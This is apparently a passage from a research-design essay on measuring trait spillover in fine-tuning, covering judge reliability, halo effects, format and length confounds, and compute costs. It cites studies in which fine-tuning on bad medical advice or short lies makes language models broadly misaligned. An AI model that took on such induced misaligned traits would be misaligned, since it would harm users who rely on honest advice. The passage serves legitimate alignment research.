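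Where possible, the team should measure traits with a program instead of a judge. To measure honesty, a program can compare factual answers with an answer key, provided the model knew the right answers before fine-tuning. To measure obedience, it can count the lines in a response when the prompt asks for exactly three. Some evidence suggests that judges do better with a fixed point of comparison, such as a source text. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026), six of seven judges made the smallest errors of the kind studied when they rated whether a summary was consistent with its source, and the largest when they rated coherence or relevance.

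Scoring kindness still requires a judge. The judge should score it in a separate request, on prompts that give the model no occasion to lie, and without seeing any earlier scores. According to *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), seeing earlier scores compromises a judge's independence.

The team can also measure the halo directly. It would write a polite and a rude version of each of several hundred true and false answers, keeping the facts the same, and have the judge rate the honesty of both. Any average difference between the polite and rude versions' ratings is halo, since the two are equally honest. Having the judge rate the kindness of matched true and false answers would show how truth affects kindness ratings, which is the effect that matters for the worked example.

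The judge model must stay the same throughout the experiment. Sunkavalli found that new versions of a model shifted essay scores by up to 133 points out of 1,000, and one provider withdrew a model partway through the study. Averaging repeated scores made them steadier but no more accurate. Using a judge with downloadable weights would avoid unannounced changes, and rescoring a fixed set of answers would reveal most other changes. Sunkavalli found that 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five version changes.

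### Format and length

Two answers with the same content can have different effects in training if their formats differ. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as computer code. For example, a question about donating blood became a request to complete a function that decides who may donate. They made similar changes to other datasets, including one about unpopular tastes in art and music. Changing the format reduced misalignment in every model and dataset they tested, by 52.5% on average.

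The internal changes also depended on format. In a Qwen model, the misalignment directions from medical advice and from unpopular tastes had a similarity of 0.80 when both datasets were conversational (1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation). The similarity was only 0.46 between the directions from the medical advice dataset and from a code version of it.

Format may carry information about character, though. A person who gives a patient dangerous advice is more obviously callous than one who writes a faulty function, so the persona account also predicts a weaker effect from the code version. The result therefore does not show that format has an effect independent of inferences about the speaker. But the result shows that a team can't reliably compare how far honesty and kindness spread if its honesty examples are in dialogue and its kindness examples are in stories.

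Length caused a similar problem in *An Emergent Mirage*, where it explained most of the models' apparent recovery from misalignment. The models seemed to recover after only 40 safe answers to financial questions, but GPT-4o had written those answers, and they were much longer than the risky ones.

Length could also create spillover between honesty and kindness. A true explanation is often longer than a lie, and a comforting reply is usually longer than a curt one. Fine-tuning on short lies might therefore shorten all the model's replies, and a judge might read the short ones as unkind. In both the corpus and the fine-tuning data, the two versions of every scene or answer should have the same number of tokens. The runs that train for honesty should use true answers of the same length as the false ones, so that a change caused by brevity appears in both directions of training.

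### What the experiment would cost

Askin and colleagues doubt that anyone could repeat their pretraining sweep in natural language. They call such a sweep "computationally prohibitive" at the scale needed for statistically meaningful results, and beyond the resources of a single study. Yet Tice and colleagues compared four models with 6.9 billion weights each, and Minder and colleagues compared five with 3 billion each.

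Each full run by Tice and colleagues took about 20,000 hours of processor time on the H100, Nvidia's data-centre processor. Pretraining computation is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of tokens, which gives estimates for the two model sizes that Minder and colleagues used. The last column covers the full design's 15 pretraining runs, with five seeds for each of the three arms.

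| Weights | Tokens | H100 hours per run | H100 hours for 15 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 100 billion | 900 | 13,000 |
| 3 billion | 500 billion | 7,900 | 119,000 |
| 6.9 billion | 550 billion | 20,000 | 300,000 |

At an assumed price of $2.50 an hour, the 15 runs would cost about $34,000, $300,000 or $750,000. The cheapest option is risky because the repeated persona that Minder and colleagues added had little effect in a model with 1.7 billion weights. The middle option is expensive for a university group, but a large AI company could easily afford it.

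The narrow fine-tuning adds little computing time. Askin and colleagues trained each adapter in 20 to 75 minutes on one processor, using models with 7 to 14 billion weights. At that rate, all 105 fine-tuned models would take between 35 and 131 hours, and training each at ten strengths would take at most about 1,300 hours.

Askin and colleagues have a point about repetition. Tice and colleagues trained one model per corpus and say that they could not afford more seeds, although they cite evidence that training is fairly stable across seeds. The number of seeds needed depends on how much the spillover varies. If its standard deviation were 5 points, as in the earlier invented example, the average of five seeds would have a standard error of 2.2 points, and the average of two would have one of 3.5. A residual of 12 points would stand out either way. Training two seeds per arm at 3 billion weights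 would take about 47,000 hours, but two seeds would give a very poor estimate of the standard deviation itself.

Writing the corpus may be harder than training on it. Tice and colleagues used six language models to produce 14.9 million documents, about 11 billion tokens, but this was only 2% of the text in one of their training runs. The rest of a decorrelated corpus could not be ordinary web text, because that would bring back the usual correlations between people's traits. Some of it could be text without characters, such as mathematics or code, but a model also needs to learn from a great many speakers.

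Computing power alone would not prevent a team from building this corpus. A model with 32 billion weights, the size of the largest open models that Tice and colleagues used to generate text, needs about two operations per weight for each token. Generating 100 billion tokens would therefore take 6.4 × 10²¹ operations, about 70% of the arithmetic in one pretraining run at 3 billion weights. Text generation uses processors less efficiently than pretraining, so it would take more processor time than this comparison suggests, but the team would generate the scenes only once because all three arms use the same ones. Checking the scenes would take more care. At 500 tokens each, there would be 200 million of them, so people could read only a small sample and would have to rely on classifiers for the rest.
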